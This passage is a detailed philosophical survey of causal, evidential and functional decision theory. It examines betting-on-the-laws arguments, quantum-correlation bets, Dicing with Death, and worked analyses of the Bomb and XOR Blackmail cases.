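Like the selective theory, Kment's theory rejects Two-box, but it also affects the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the facts settle the agent's choice, and the agent considers its two options equally likely. The calculation is then the same as for an FDT agent who is unsure how the predictor works, so one-boxing is better when w is above about 0.1%. A credence of only 0.2% that the past and the laws settle the agent's choice is enough to give w that value. On Kment's theory, then, anyone who takes determinism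 at all seriously should take one box, and most defenders of CDT will find that unacceptable.

Kment's theory also makes exceptions to Bet. In one of his examples, the agent's evidence leaves three possibilities:

- L is true, and L and the past determine that the agent denies L (60%).
- L is true, and L and the past determine that the agent endorses L (10%).
- L is false, and the laws leave the choice open (30%).

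The agent is 70% confident in L. To assess endorsing L, it sets aside the 60% possibility that L is true and it is bound to deny L, which leaves L true in 10 cases out of 40. To assess denying L, it sets aside the 10% possibility that L is true and it is bound to endorse L, which leaves L false in 30 cases out of 90. Endorsing L is therefore right with probability 25% and denying it with probability 33%, so the agent should deny L even though it considers L probably true. Kment finds this plausible because an agent who might endorse L can ignore the possibility that it is bound to deny L.

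### Credences that shift with the decision

Fusco accepts Elga's proof but questions its assumption that the agent acts on the same credences in both problems. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards an act changes a CDT agent's credence about what a predictor has forecast. The prizes affect which way the agent leans, so it may start with the same credences in both problems but act on different ones. On this view, the agent can endorse D in one problem and two-box in the other without contradiction.

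She illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. The woman is 75% confident that a predictor expects her to stay.

- In one problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expects the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expects her to go. Staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. The woman leans towards staying and becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken.
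- In the other, the predictor has paid $20 into the woman's account if she expects her to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is always $5 better, so the woman goes and becomes surer that the predictor expected it.

This shows that CDT can recommend different acts to people with the same initial credences, but it doesn't seem to be enough for Betting on the Laws. Elga's algebra holds for any credences, including those of an agent who has deliberated and become nearly certain that it will endorse D. If supposing another act leaves the past unchanged, endorsing D is worth at most the agent's credence in H, and denying D is worth at least that much. Fusco deliberately doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. But her agent must apparently hold the laws fixed to endorse D in one problem, and the past fixed to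 two-box in the other.

On a contextualist view, what we hold fixed when supposing an act depends on the decision. Calum McNamara defends a contextualist form of CDT. Elga classes this approach as rejecting Suppositional, because his definition requires the same way of supposing an act in every decision. He objects that there is no obvious general rule for what to hold fixed, especially when one choice combines both bets.

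Fusco considers an agent that faces both problems at once. Raising its hand wins the bet on D if D is true, and keeping it down gains T. Keeping the hand down no longer dominates unless T is worth more than the bet, so CDT isn't committed in advance to either act. But this doesn't settle whether a contextualist should hold the past or the laws fixed.

### Is the agent still choosing?

Some defenders of CDT say these problems don't contain a decision, so their theory can't give bad advice in them. Howard Sobel argued the agent can't consistently think that both acts are open to it. Sandgren and Williamson reply that his reasoning would apply to every choice a determinist makes, including whether to carry an umbrella.

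James Joyce thinks a determinist can treat taking an umbrella as a real choice, because its value depends on whether it rains and not on a proposition that fixes what she will do. In Betting on the Past, the payoffs do depend on such a proposition, so when she works out which row of the payoff table she is in, she is finding something out rather than choosing.

Sandgren and Williamson answer him with a problem in which each possible state rules out one act and leaves two open:

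| | State P | State Q | State R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 (ruled out) | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) |

The agent has a choice whichever state is actual, and the advice seems clear. Act 1 is certain to yield 0, while the other two acts are certain to yield 10. But if the agent gives each state a credence of one third, CDT values Act 1 at 33.3 and the others at 6.7. Joyce's account of deliberation doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the agent 89% confident that it will take Act 1. The selective theory gives the right answer here, which makes it hard to say that decision theory should have no advice whenever the states carry information about the agent's choice.

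Under Demski's rule for menus, both acts are available regardless of which one the agent's procedure will return. The agent doesn't know which act the past has determined, and normally finds out only by deciding. In this sense it is still choosing, although anyone who thinks freedom requires more than one physically possible act will disagree.

### CDT, or one account of counterfactuals?

Betting on the Past meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. Two procedures that choose the same bet always get the same payout, so the problem doesn't penalize a procedure for how it reasons. The agents' beliefs can also be calibrated under both theories. A CDT agent who is certain that it will take Bet 1 is correctly certain that P is false, and an EDT agent who is certain that it will take Bet 2 is correctly certain that P is true. The two agents disagree only about what would have happened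 if they had acted otherwise, which no record of results can settle.

But someone also has to pay out the bets. Billie can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so the obvious method is to watch Suzie's hand and infer whether P is true. Her act then causes the payout. Raising her hand makes her lose $1 and lowering it makes her win $1, so CDT recommends Bet 2 under any account of counterfactuals. For the case to count against CDT, the payment would have to depend on the ancient state and not on her hand, even in a world where a miracle moved her hand. This makes the problem less realistic than Ahmed suggests. Elga's case needs no bookmaker because his agent prefers H to be true, but few people care whether the state of the world in 1900 guaranteed that they would raise a hand.

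The result also depends on what we count as a cause. On Peter Menzies and Huw Price's theory, causes are roughly the things a free agent could use to control something else. Suzie's act is then a cause of the ancient state, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is about causation at all. He allows that someone who accepts the theory can instead conclude from his argument that everything we do influences the distant past.

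On its own, Betting on the Laws tests CDT together with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, because CDT endorses L if the laws are held fixed. Elga's pair of problems is a broader test, because no change to the counterfactuals lets a suppositional theory satisfy both Bet and Two-box, but the pair still doesn't show which premise is false. FDT's defenders have no general commitment to Two-box, but they have to say whether the state of the world in 1900 depends on what the agent's decision function returns. If it does, an FDT agent will raise its hand when H is valuable enough. If it doesn't, FDT holds the past fixed and has the same problem as CDT.

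## Quantum correlations, randomness and how to report a result that depends on physics

Betting on the Past uses a strange proposition about 10 million BC to link an agent's choice to something it can't affect. Physicists can produce strange correlations in a laboratory by measuring pairs of entangled particles, and some philosophers have designed bets on them that seem to make CDT lose money. Physics also matters in cases with predictors, because a predictor may not be able to foresee a random event.

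### Two devices with three settings

A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to device A and the other to device B. Each device has three settings and shows "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives. Quantum mechanics predicts the following pattern:

- At any setting, each device shows "yes" half the time.
- When the devices have the same setting, they always agree.
- When they have different settings, they agree 25% of the time.

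If both particles left the source with the same instructions, such as "yes at settings 1 and 2, no at setting 3", that would explain the perfect agreement but not the 25%. With three settings and two possible answers, at least two of the answers must be alike. The devices agree at all three pairs of different settings if all the answers are alike, and at one of the three pairs if only two are. So unless the instructions are correlated with the settings, the devices should agree at least a third of the time, averaged over the three pairs.

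This is a simple form of Bell's theorem. As Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026) state it, no description of such an experiment can be local, assign definite results to measurements nobody makes, and avoid a conspiracy between the settings and the particles' hidden state all at once. Experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions, so at least one of these assumptions is false, but researchers still disagree about which.

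### The bets

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, argue that CDT can advise betting against these statistics. ("EPR" stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who first described such correlations.) Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, discusses a version from Ahmed's book. The agent first picks two different settings, one for each device. It then takes one of two free bets, which pay $2 if the devices agree or $1 if they disagree. At the quantum rates, the bets are worth

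- Same: 0.25 × $2 = $0.50
- Different: 0.75 × $1 = $0.75

so EDT recommends "different".

Suppose a CDT agent thinks the particles already carry instructions, which its choice of settings can't affect. It therefore holds its credences about the instructions fixed when it compares settings. If it is 10% confident that all three answers are alike, and otherwise treats the settings symmetrically, its credence in agreement is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40% for each pair. It values "same" at $0.80 and "different" at $0.60, so it takes "same", and averages $0.50. Whatever its credences about the instructions, its best "same" bet looks at least as good to it as its best "different" bet.

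Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about the experiment and find this conflict under three of them. Each leaves a correlation without a causal explanation.

| Hypothesis | What is correlated without a causal connection |
|---|---|
| A2 | The particles' instructions and the settings the agent will choose |
| B2 | The readings on the two devices |
| C2 | The reading on one device and the setting of the other |

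A2 has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The particles already carry instructions that are correlated with the agent's choice, although the choice doesn't cause them.

Under B2 and C2 there are no instructions, but Ahmed and Caulton argue that a CDT agent must still reason as if there were. They assume that, given the settings, the chance of a reading on one device doesn't depend on the agent's bet, the other device's reading or the other device's setting. Suppose both devices are at setting 1, and let x and y be their chances of showing "yes". They always agree, so

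xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1

The only solutions have both chances equal to 0 or both equal to 1. Each reading is then certain in advance, as it would be if the particles carried instructions.

Ahmed and Caulton claim that any non-zero credence in one of the three hypotheses is enough to cause trouble for CDT. To see why, suppose a CDT agent has a 10% credence in A2, and expects agreement a third of the time if A2 is true and 25% of the time otherwise. Its overall credence in agreement is then 25.8%. If we change the prize for "same" to $2.90, the agent values "same" at $0.749 and "different" at $0.742, so it takes "same". At the quantum rates, "same" is worth $0.725 and "different" $0.75. With a smaller credence in A2, the critic needs a prize closer to $3.

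Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, had made a similar argument with a game between two cities. Alice has a row of boxes, and each has a twin in Charlie's city. Both players press a red or a green button on each box, which releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. If a and b are the numbers on Alice's and Charlie's marbles, Alice's score is the sum of four averages:

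F = ⟨a(red) b(red)⟩ + ⟨a(red) b(green)⟩ + ⟨a(green) b(red)⟩ − ⟨a(green) b(green)⟩

If the numbers are already on the marbles and unrelated to the buttons the players press, F should be at most about 2 over many boxes. Entangled particles can raise F to about 2.83. Alice can take $1,000, or play and win $1,000,000 if F exceeds 2.8. Cavalcanti argues that a CDT agent who thinks the numbers were fixed in advance will take the $1,000, although nearly everyone who plays wins the million.

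Ahmed and Caulton reject this argument because it treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's acts. Charlie's choices are part of the state of the world for Alice, and her credences should reflect what she knows about their correlation with the marbles. Ahmed and Caulton's own bets avoid the problem because a single agent chooses both settings.

### Must a causal theory ignore correlations without causes?

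Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, dispute the assumption that a CDT agent must treat events as statistically independent if neither causes the other. They think CDT is about physical dependences, which are usually but not necessarily causal. A CDT agent should match its credences to the chances that quantum theory gives, and will then bet on "different", as an EDT agent does.

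They also point out that Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions contradict the hypotheses B2 and C2. Under B2, the two readings are not independent given the settings, and under C2, one device's reading depends on the other's setting. Someone who accepts either hypothesis has no reason to accept chances that rule it out. Anyone who did accept those chances would bet against the evidence under EDT as well.

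Schwarz makes much the same objection. Suppose we have already run the experiment with both devices at setting 3, but the agent hasn't seen the result. We offer it a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if the devices agree. Devices that are both at setting 3 must agree, so these already have. Buying the ticket doesn't cause them to agree, but that is no reason to put the chance of agreement at one half.

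Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They say that the chances relevant to CDT may vary from run to run and needn't match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the chances in every run satisfy Bell's inequality, so does their average. The frequencies can violate it only if the settings are correlated with conditions at the source, which is the claim made in A2.

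This reply seems to work for B2 and C2, but A2 is harder to dismiss. Koberinski and colleagues say the instructions in Ahmed and Caulton's example belong to a class of hidden-variable theories that a theorem by Bell, Kochen and Specker rules out. But we can easily write instructions that fit this experiment if we let them depend on the agent's future choice. For example, when the agent is going to choose settings 1 and 2, the particles could carry the same answer for both settings in a quarter of cases.

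A CDT agent who believes A2 therefore has the same reason to bet on "same" as it has to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But few people believe A2. Gill and colleagues disagree with one another about how to interpret the experiments, but all three reject a conspiracy between the settings and the particles.

Koberinski and colleagues also have to explain why their version of CDT uses one non-causal correlation and ignores another. They still recommend two-boxing in a small Newcomb problem where the forecast is based on a personality test. They distinguish the cases on the grounds that common causes don't account for quantum correlations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind can explain both the forecast and the choice, whereas nothing earlier explains the devices' agreement on B2 and C2 in this way.

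### What randomness does to a predictor

If a choice depends on a physically random event, a predictor who doesn't know the result can't be certain of the choice. But she may still be very accurate. If she knows everything else about the agent, and random events in its brain reverse its choice 1% of the time, she will be right 99% of the time. Random events would have to reverse nearly half the agent's choices before EDT stopped recommending one box.

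*Decisions are not about changing the world* draws a similar conclusion. Quantum events limit how accurate a model of the world can be, because we can predict them only probabilistically, but the essay finds no other implications for how we experience free will.

A fair quantum coin has a larger effect. If an agent lets it choose between one box and two, and the predictor can only guess, her forecasts are right half the time. The agent averages 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, which is more than a two-boxer gets and much less than a one-boxer. (Under Nozick's original rules, the predictor would leave the box empty.)

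Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability either. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions. But nobody can normally know these positions precisely enough to predict the result of an individual measurement, so the results look random.

A random event can also be easy to predict from another event. If an agent bases its choice on device A at setting 1, someone who reads device B at the same setting knows what the agent will choose, although each reading on its own is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A test case should therefore specify what the predictor can find out, not just whether the laws of nature are deterministic.

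### Dicing with Death

In Death in Damascus, the traveller dies if she chooses the city where Death is waiting. Ahmed's Dicing with Death (2014) makes the journey to Aleppo free and adds a merchant who sells the use of a fair coin. If the traveller pays, the coin determines which city she goes to. Death can predict whether she will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

Suppose life is worth 10 to her, death 0 and the merchant's fee 1. If p is her credence that Death is in Aleppo, CDT values her options at

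- Aleppo: 10(1 − p)
- Damascus: 10p
- Coin: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

CDT always values at least one of the cities at 5 or more, so it never recommends the coin. If Death forecasts her unaided choices with 99% accuracy, EDT values either city at 0.1 and the coin at 4, so it recommends the coin. Ahmed thinks buying the coin toss is clearly right and that the case refutes CDT.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the calculation but denies that buying the toss is the only rational choice. A CDT agent who keeps deliberating ends up evenly divided between the cities. If she can then pick one at random, either in her head or by tossing the penny she would have paid the merchant, she has no reason to buy his toss.

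This doesn't help if Death can foresee how she will break the tie. Lu doubts that he could, because her past behaviour includes no record of how she acts after meeting Death, and a simulation of her deliberation would also end undecided. But a tie-break that seems random to the traveller needn't be random to Death. If she always picks the city she thought of first, a simulation that includes this habit would predict her choice. Similarly, if a program breaks ties using "random" numbers from a fixed formula, a copy of the program would predict its choice.

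Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements before he dives. The gadget makes this information useless and raises the chance of a goal to 50%, so CDT recommends using it. The second goalkeeper decides which way to dive as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him only leaves a scar, and that people favour the coin because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

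The second penalty is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges by average results. If the goalkeeper can't predict the gadget, kickers who use it still score half the time, while the others score 1% of the time. Lu concedes that CDT agents will fare badly in Dicing with Death if the problem is possible and they can't randomise for free, but blames their situation. Two-boxers give the same answer when critics ask why they aren't rich.

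Schwarz considers what Death can foresee in *Dicing with death*, which distinguishes four cases. With our fee of 1, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent who ends undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4, by buying the toss |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0, by choosing a city |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4, by buying the toss |
| Both | 0 | 0, by choosing a city |

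CDT does better in the first two rows, but only because its follower can leave the choice to an unpredictable tie-break and EDT's follower can't. If we give both agents this option, EDT also recommends it, and its follower averages 5. The third row is Ahmed's case.

Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in that case. An undecided traveller knows that Death will foresee her tie-break and be waiting for her, so indecision is worth 0. Going straight to either city looks better, but as soon as she leans towards one, the other looks better. If she is sure she will buy the toss, going straight to a city looks better than buying it, by the amount of the fee. So no state of mind is stable, and CDT may have no advice unless its defenders add a rule for such cases. Schwarz suggests that the decision to buy the toss is the best of the unstable states. If so, a defender of CDT could agree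 with Ahmed about what to do.

### Many worlds and the direction of time

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Ahmed and Caulton concede that none of the conflicts they describe arises on this interpretation.

The interpretation also raises the question of what a probability could be when every result occurs. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (Wallace 2002) defends and extends an argument by the physicist David Deutsch that derives the quantum probabilities from principles of rational preference. Wallace concludes that decision theory gives supporters of the interpretation most or all of what they need from probability. On this account, an agent should weight each branch by the standard quantum rule and then maximise expected utility as usual.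 In the example with entangled particles, "different" wins in branches with 75% of the total weight, so a bet on "different" is still worth $0.75.

The many-worlds interpretation and de Broglie–Bohm theory are both deterministic, so someone who dismisses Betting on the Past because physics is quantum has to say which interpretation they accept.

A related question is why an agent should treat its choices as affecting only the future, when the microscopic laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future. One answer is that we can often describe large-scale events with a graph whose arrows all run from earlier to later. If someone disturbs part of such a system from outside, we can predict the results by intervening on the graph, as CDT does. A deterministic agent can therefore imagine doing each act, work out what would follow and choose the act with the best result.

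This argument explains how an agent can choose in a deterministic world and why natural selection might favour agents who reason causally. It doesn't show that CDT is right about predictors. In a world full of Newcomb problems, selection might favour one-boxers instead.

### Reporting a result that depends on physics

The following four rules are a synthesis, and none of the philosophers above proposes them as a set.

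A report should separate what the agent believes about physics from what is true. In the entangled-particle bets, "same" averages $0.50 and "different" $0.75 whichever interpretation is correct, but a CDT agent's choice depends on what it believes about the particles. If it believes that they carry instructions unrelated to the settings, it is wrong about the physics, and its losses are not evidence about CDT. Ahmed and Caulton criticise an earlier example by Joseph Berkovitz on these grounds. If the agent believes A2, its expectations for each pair of settings can match the frequencies, and its losses result from how CDT uses those beliefs.

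One way to test a result that depends on physics is to weaken the physical assumption and check whether the verdict changes. The conflict between EDT and CDT in Dicing with Death doesn't require a perfect predictor or a truly random coin, only that Death forecast the traveller considerably better than he forecasts the coin. At our prices, EDT recommends the coin as long as Death forecasts the traveller's unaided choices with more than 60% accuracy, while CDT rejects it at any accuracy. If Death is 99% accurate about her unaided choices, EDT recommends buying the toss until he can forecast the coin about 89% of the time.

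If a result still depends on physics, that dependence should be stated as a condition. For example, an agent who believes A2, and who follows a form of CDT that holds the particles' instructions fixed, may choose a bet worth $0.50 over one worth $0.75. Reporting this as "Quantum mechanics refutes CDT" omits both conditions. The results for B2 and C2 also require the disputed assumption that CDT ignores correlations without causes. For Dicing with Death, the condition is that Death can foresee the traveller's tie-break.

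A physical fact doesn't settle which standard of rationality is right. *Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that physics leaves us no power to change the world by deciding, so a decision only reveals which possible world we live in. On this view, if the predictor is perfect, there is no possible world in which a two-boxer wins, and the essay calls Newcomb's problem trivial. A two-boxer can accept this physics and still judge each act against its alternatives with the contents of the boxes held fixed. Similarly, if the traveller's tie-break turned out to be a quantum event that Death couldn't foresee, undecided CDT agents would average 5 instead of 0. We would then know that they survive more often, but not whether average survival is the right measure of a rational choice.

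## Two disputed cases checked from start to finish

Critics of FDT often rely on a case called Bomb, and critics of EDT on one called XOR Blackmail. In each case, the agent learns something that makes the criticised theory's recommendation look absurd.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, forecast "Right", and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had forecast "Left", she would have put no bomb there. She left a note explaining this. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

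CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. He finds this recommendation more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, points out in a comment that the description leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, which is free, so the predictor almost always leaves that box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and the agent's response to the bomb had no effect on the prediction. UDT therefore recommends Right too, so the theories agree in this version of the case.

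The theories disagree if the simulated agent sees the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), an essay on decision theories associated with the online forum LessWrong, restates the case as "Bomb\*" to make this explicit. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, which is a more sensible penalty because the agent has nowhere left to spend money. We will use its account of the simulation but keep the $100.

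### Where the two policies break even

Let L be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death. Any sensible agent takes Left when it is empty, so the policies differ only in what the agent does when it sees a bomb.

- **Take Left anyway:** the predictor leaves the box empty except once in 10²⁴ times, so the average loss is L × 10⁻²⁴.
- **Take Right:** the predictor nearly always plants the bomb, so the average loss is just under $100.

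The two policies have equal expected value when L is about $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the Left policy costs it an average of $10⁻¹⁷. An agent that would accept no risk of death for any amount of money should adopt the Right policy, and FDT would recommend it.

One commenter on MacAskill's critique suspects the numbers confuse people, whichever theory they hold. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 and had a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making prediction errors more common. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the Left policy costs $10 on average and the Right policy $99. Under FDT, an agent who sees the fine still pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100, which looks odd but much less horrifying.

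### Which standard is in use?

An adviser who arrives after the agent has seen the bomb should recommend Right. The agent knows what will happen if it takes either box, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies. MacAskill anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of these outcomes, and replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

If we judge policies, Left wins as long as L is below $10²⁶. Demski compares someone who objects to this result with a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison leaves out the important fact that the agent can still walk away from the bomb, whereas the gambler can't take back the stake. Demski would answer that the predictor plants bombs for agents who would walk away.

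Another commenter, who edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, gives an example in which an agent can earn less by following Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. If the agent calls the toss correctly, it may claim $2. If not, it owes $1 but can refuse to pay. The predictor honours a claim only if she forecasts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay, so it never collects and averages $0. MacAskill can accept this result and hold, in line with his global CDT, that the best disposition sometimes leads to wrong acts.

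### Fairness, options and calibration in Bomb

Bomb is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent would choose. It resembles the empty-box variant of the transparent boxes, where the better policy includes a choice the agent hardly ever has to carry out.

All the agents have coherent preferences and choose between the same two boxes. A critic should say whether the agents could have committed to a box before the simulation, because a CDT agent would then pay almost $100 to commit itself to Left, provided L is well below $10²⁶. It would pay nothing to do so after the simulation.

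The case also passes the observation-calibration test in *coherent care*. An agent who sees a bomb is certain that there is one, and is right whenever it really sees one. An agent with the Left policy must also conclude that the predictor has made her one-in-10²⁴ mistake, and it is right about that too.

The stricter test counts the occasions on which the predictor imagines the agent seeing a bomb. An agent with the Left policy sees 10²⁴ imaginary bombs for each real one, so it should be almost certain that it is in the simulation. An agent with the Right policy sees about one imaginary bomb for each real one. If both care only about what happens to the real agent, CDT recommends that each keep its policy, so even under this test it doesn't give a single answer to Bomb. The first agent has almost no chance of being burned if it takes Left. If the second switched to Left, it would accept a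 50% chance of losing $10 million for a 50% chance of saving $100.

Wei Dai adds that a selfish agent who might be simulated would take Right, since its choice matters to it only if it is real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it assigns utilities to whole world histories and doesn't mark one person in them as "me". One reply in the same discussion is that even a selfish agent would commit to Left before opening its eyes. Dai accepts this but doesn't see why someone who made no such commitment should act as if they had.

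### Does FDT really recommend Left?

FDT recommends Left only if the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, so this dependence is easy to justify. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, thinks an agent should take Right if the predictor used some other method and the agent already knows the forecast.

The recommendation to take Left also requires an updateless form of FDT. The updateful version would recommend taking Right after seeing the bomb, just as it recommends taking both transparent boxes after seeing the million. Demski regards FDT as an umbrella term and prefers to defend UDT, which clearly recommends Left.

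MacAskill also argues that no fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. If he is right, FDT doesn't clearly recommend Left, which makes it harder for him to rely on this case. He can still present the two objections as a dilemma, arguing that FDT gives either terrible advice or none.

### One error in a trillion trillion

No track record could establish this error rate. If the predictor had made one forecast every second since the Big Bang, the chance that she had made any mistake would be only about one in two million. Someone would have to derive the rate from how she works, and random events in the agent's brain would have to affect its choice less than once in 10²⁴ times.

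But the theories would still disagree at much higher error rates. With life valued at $10 million, the Left policy is better whenever the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. At an error rate of 1%, the Left policy costs $100,000 on average and the Right policy costs $99, so FDT recommends Right, as the other theories do.

The possibility that the story is false matters more than the possibility that the predictor errs. Suppose the agent initially gives a small probability h to the note being a hoax, and that a hoax would include a bomb half the time, whatever the agent would do. The Left policy then loses an extra 0.5 × h × $10 million on average, and is better only if h is below about one in 50,000. Hardly anyone could be that sure of a story about a nearly perfect predictor, so FDT recommends Right for a realistic agent.

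An updateless agent still burns if it is very trusting. Suppose h is one in a trillion. On seeing the bomb, an agent with the Left policy should consider a hoax about 500 billion times more likely than a genuine mistake, so it should be almost certain that its choice never affected the bomb. Yet the Left policy still has the lower average loss by the agent's prior, so the updateless agent takes Left. According to the essay on commitment theory, anyone who really saw the bomb should rethink all their assumptions, but this advice helps the updateless agent only if its doubts were large enough to begin with.

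### What critics and defenders conclude about Bomb

MacAskill concludes that any form of FDT violates one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. Schwarz traces the disagreement to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Demski, by contrast, thinks Left is the best choice according to the probabilities that define the problem.

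*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes a compromise: critics can keep calling Left irrational but accept that they should commit now to doing whatever they would have wanted to commit to. According to the essay, this "great commitment" leads to the same choices as FDT, though we don't know whether a person could keep it in front of a live bomb.

The compromise works when the predictor examines people after they commit. But MacAskill's predictor is long dead, and if she ran her simulation before the agent committed, a CDT agent has no causal reason to commit to Left. The essay's argument would therefore not persuade a staunch critic in the case that divides the two sides.

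Bomb therefore doesn't show that FDT fails by the policy standard. But MacAskill can fairly count the case against the standard itself, because it shows how much someone who accepts the standard may have to give up after learning that things have gone badly.

### XOR Blackmail

Levinstein and Soares use a different letter-writer against EDT. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the two is true: she has termites, or she would pay. Logicians call this relation "XOR". The letter explains all this. The letter has the same structure as the request to Fallenstein's investor, who paid $100 million for fear of a scandal.

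Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and let q be the probability of termites.

| | Termites (probability q) | No termites (probability 1 − q) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 |
| She would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | q × $1,000,000 |

The paying policy loses an extra (1 − q) × $1,000. If q is 1%, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers $10,000.

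Levinstein and Soares's formulas make the difference exactly $1,000 because they include the $1,000 payment even when the payer has termites. With an accurate predictor, a payer with termites never receives a letter, so she has nothing to pay. Soares uses the lower figure in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

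Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying. Given the letter, if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because neither her act nor her decision function affects the termites.

### Which people should we compare?

One commenter on *Found Paper*, a post by the gears to ascension (2023), defends paying. The letter rules out two of the four combinations in the table, and of the two that remain, the one in which she pays is $999,000 better. Soares's correspondent similarly thought that the best strategy is refusing at the start and paying once the letter arrives.

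We can see why this is tempting by imagining 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with termites in 1% of houses.

| | Houses with termites | People who get a letter | Average loss of those who get one | Average loss of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 10 | 990 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refusers | 10 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The payers and the refusers have ten infested houses each. Among people holding letters, the payers are far better off because the letters go to payers who don't have termites and refusers who do. Comparing only letter holders therefore makes paying seem to prevent termites.

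Soares describes a choice between two pairs of possibilities. If the woman would pay, the letter comes only when the house is clean, and if she would refuse, it comes only when the house is infested. She can decide which pair is consistent with the predictor's accuracy, but she can't make clean houses more common. He therefore says she should not update on the letter when deciding what to do.

EDT's defender answers that the right choice depends on when we evaluate it. Before the letter arrives, an EDT agent would commit itself to refusing, and at q = 1% it would pay up to $990 to do so. After the letter arrives, paying is better given what the agent knows. This position is consistent if we compare only people with the same evidence. But it implies that an EDT agent would pay to stop its later self from following EDT, which counts against EDT under the design standard.

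### Fairness and calibration in XOR Blackmail

The predictor responds only to what the woman would do on receiving the letter, so the case is fair. Everyone has the same two options, paying or refusing. The beliefs also pass the observation test, because a payer who receives a letter is right to conclude that she has no termites, and a refuser is right to conclude that she does. Neither woman can learn from the frequencies about the act she never performs.

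Under the stricter test, the result depends on how we count. The predictor imagines the woman reading the letter in every run, whether or not he sends it. If we count all the runs where this state of belief occurs, the frequency of termites is q for both payers and refusers. Paying is then no evidence about termites, and EDT recommends refusing.

If we instead count each occurrence separately, a payer reads two letters (one of them imaginary) in a run without termites and one in a run with them. A refuser reads one in a run without termites and two in a run with them. At q = 1%, the probability of termites is 0.5% for a payer and 2% for a refuser. That difference in probability is worth nearly $15,000, so EDT still pays.

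### Does an EDT agent that knows its own policy still pay?

If an agent thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, and q is 1%, the letter leaves her credence in termites at 1%. But it makes her 99% confident that she will pay, because most letters go to payers.

Suppose she knows that she will pay. She then knows why the letter came and that her house is clean, so the $1,000 appears to buy nothing. But EDT can't compare paying with refusing unless it has a value for refusing, and refusing has probability zero. If we give her a trembling hand, meaning a small chance of refusing by accident, the value of refusing depends on whether the predictor can foresee the accident.

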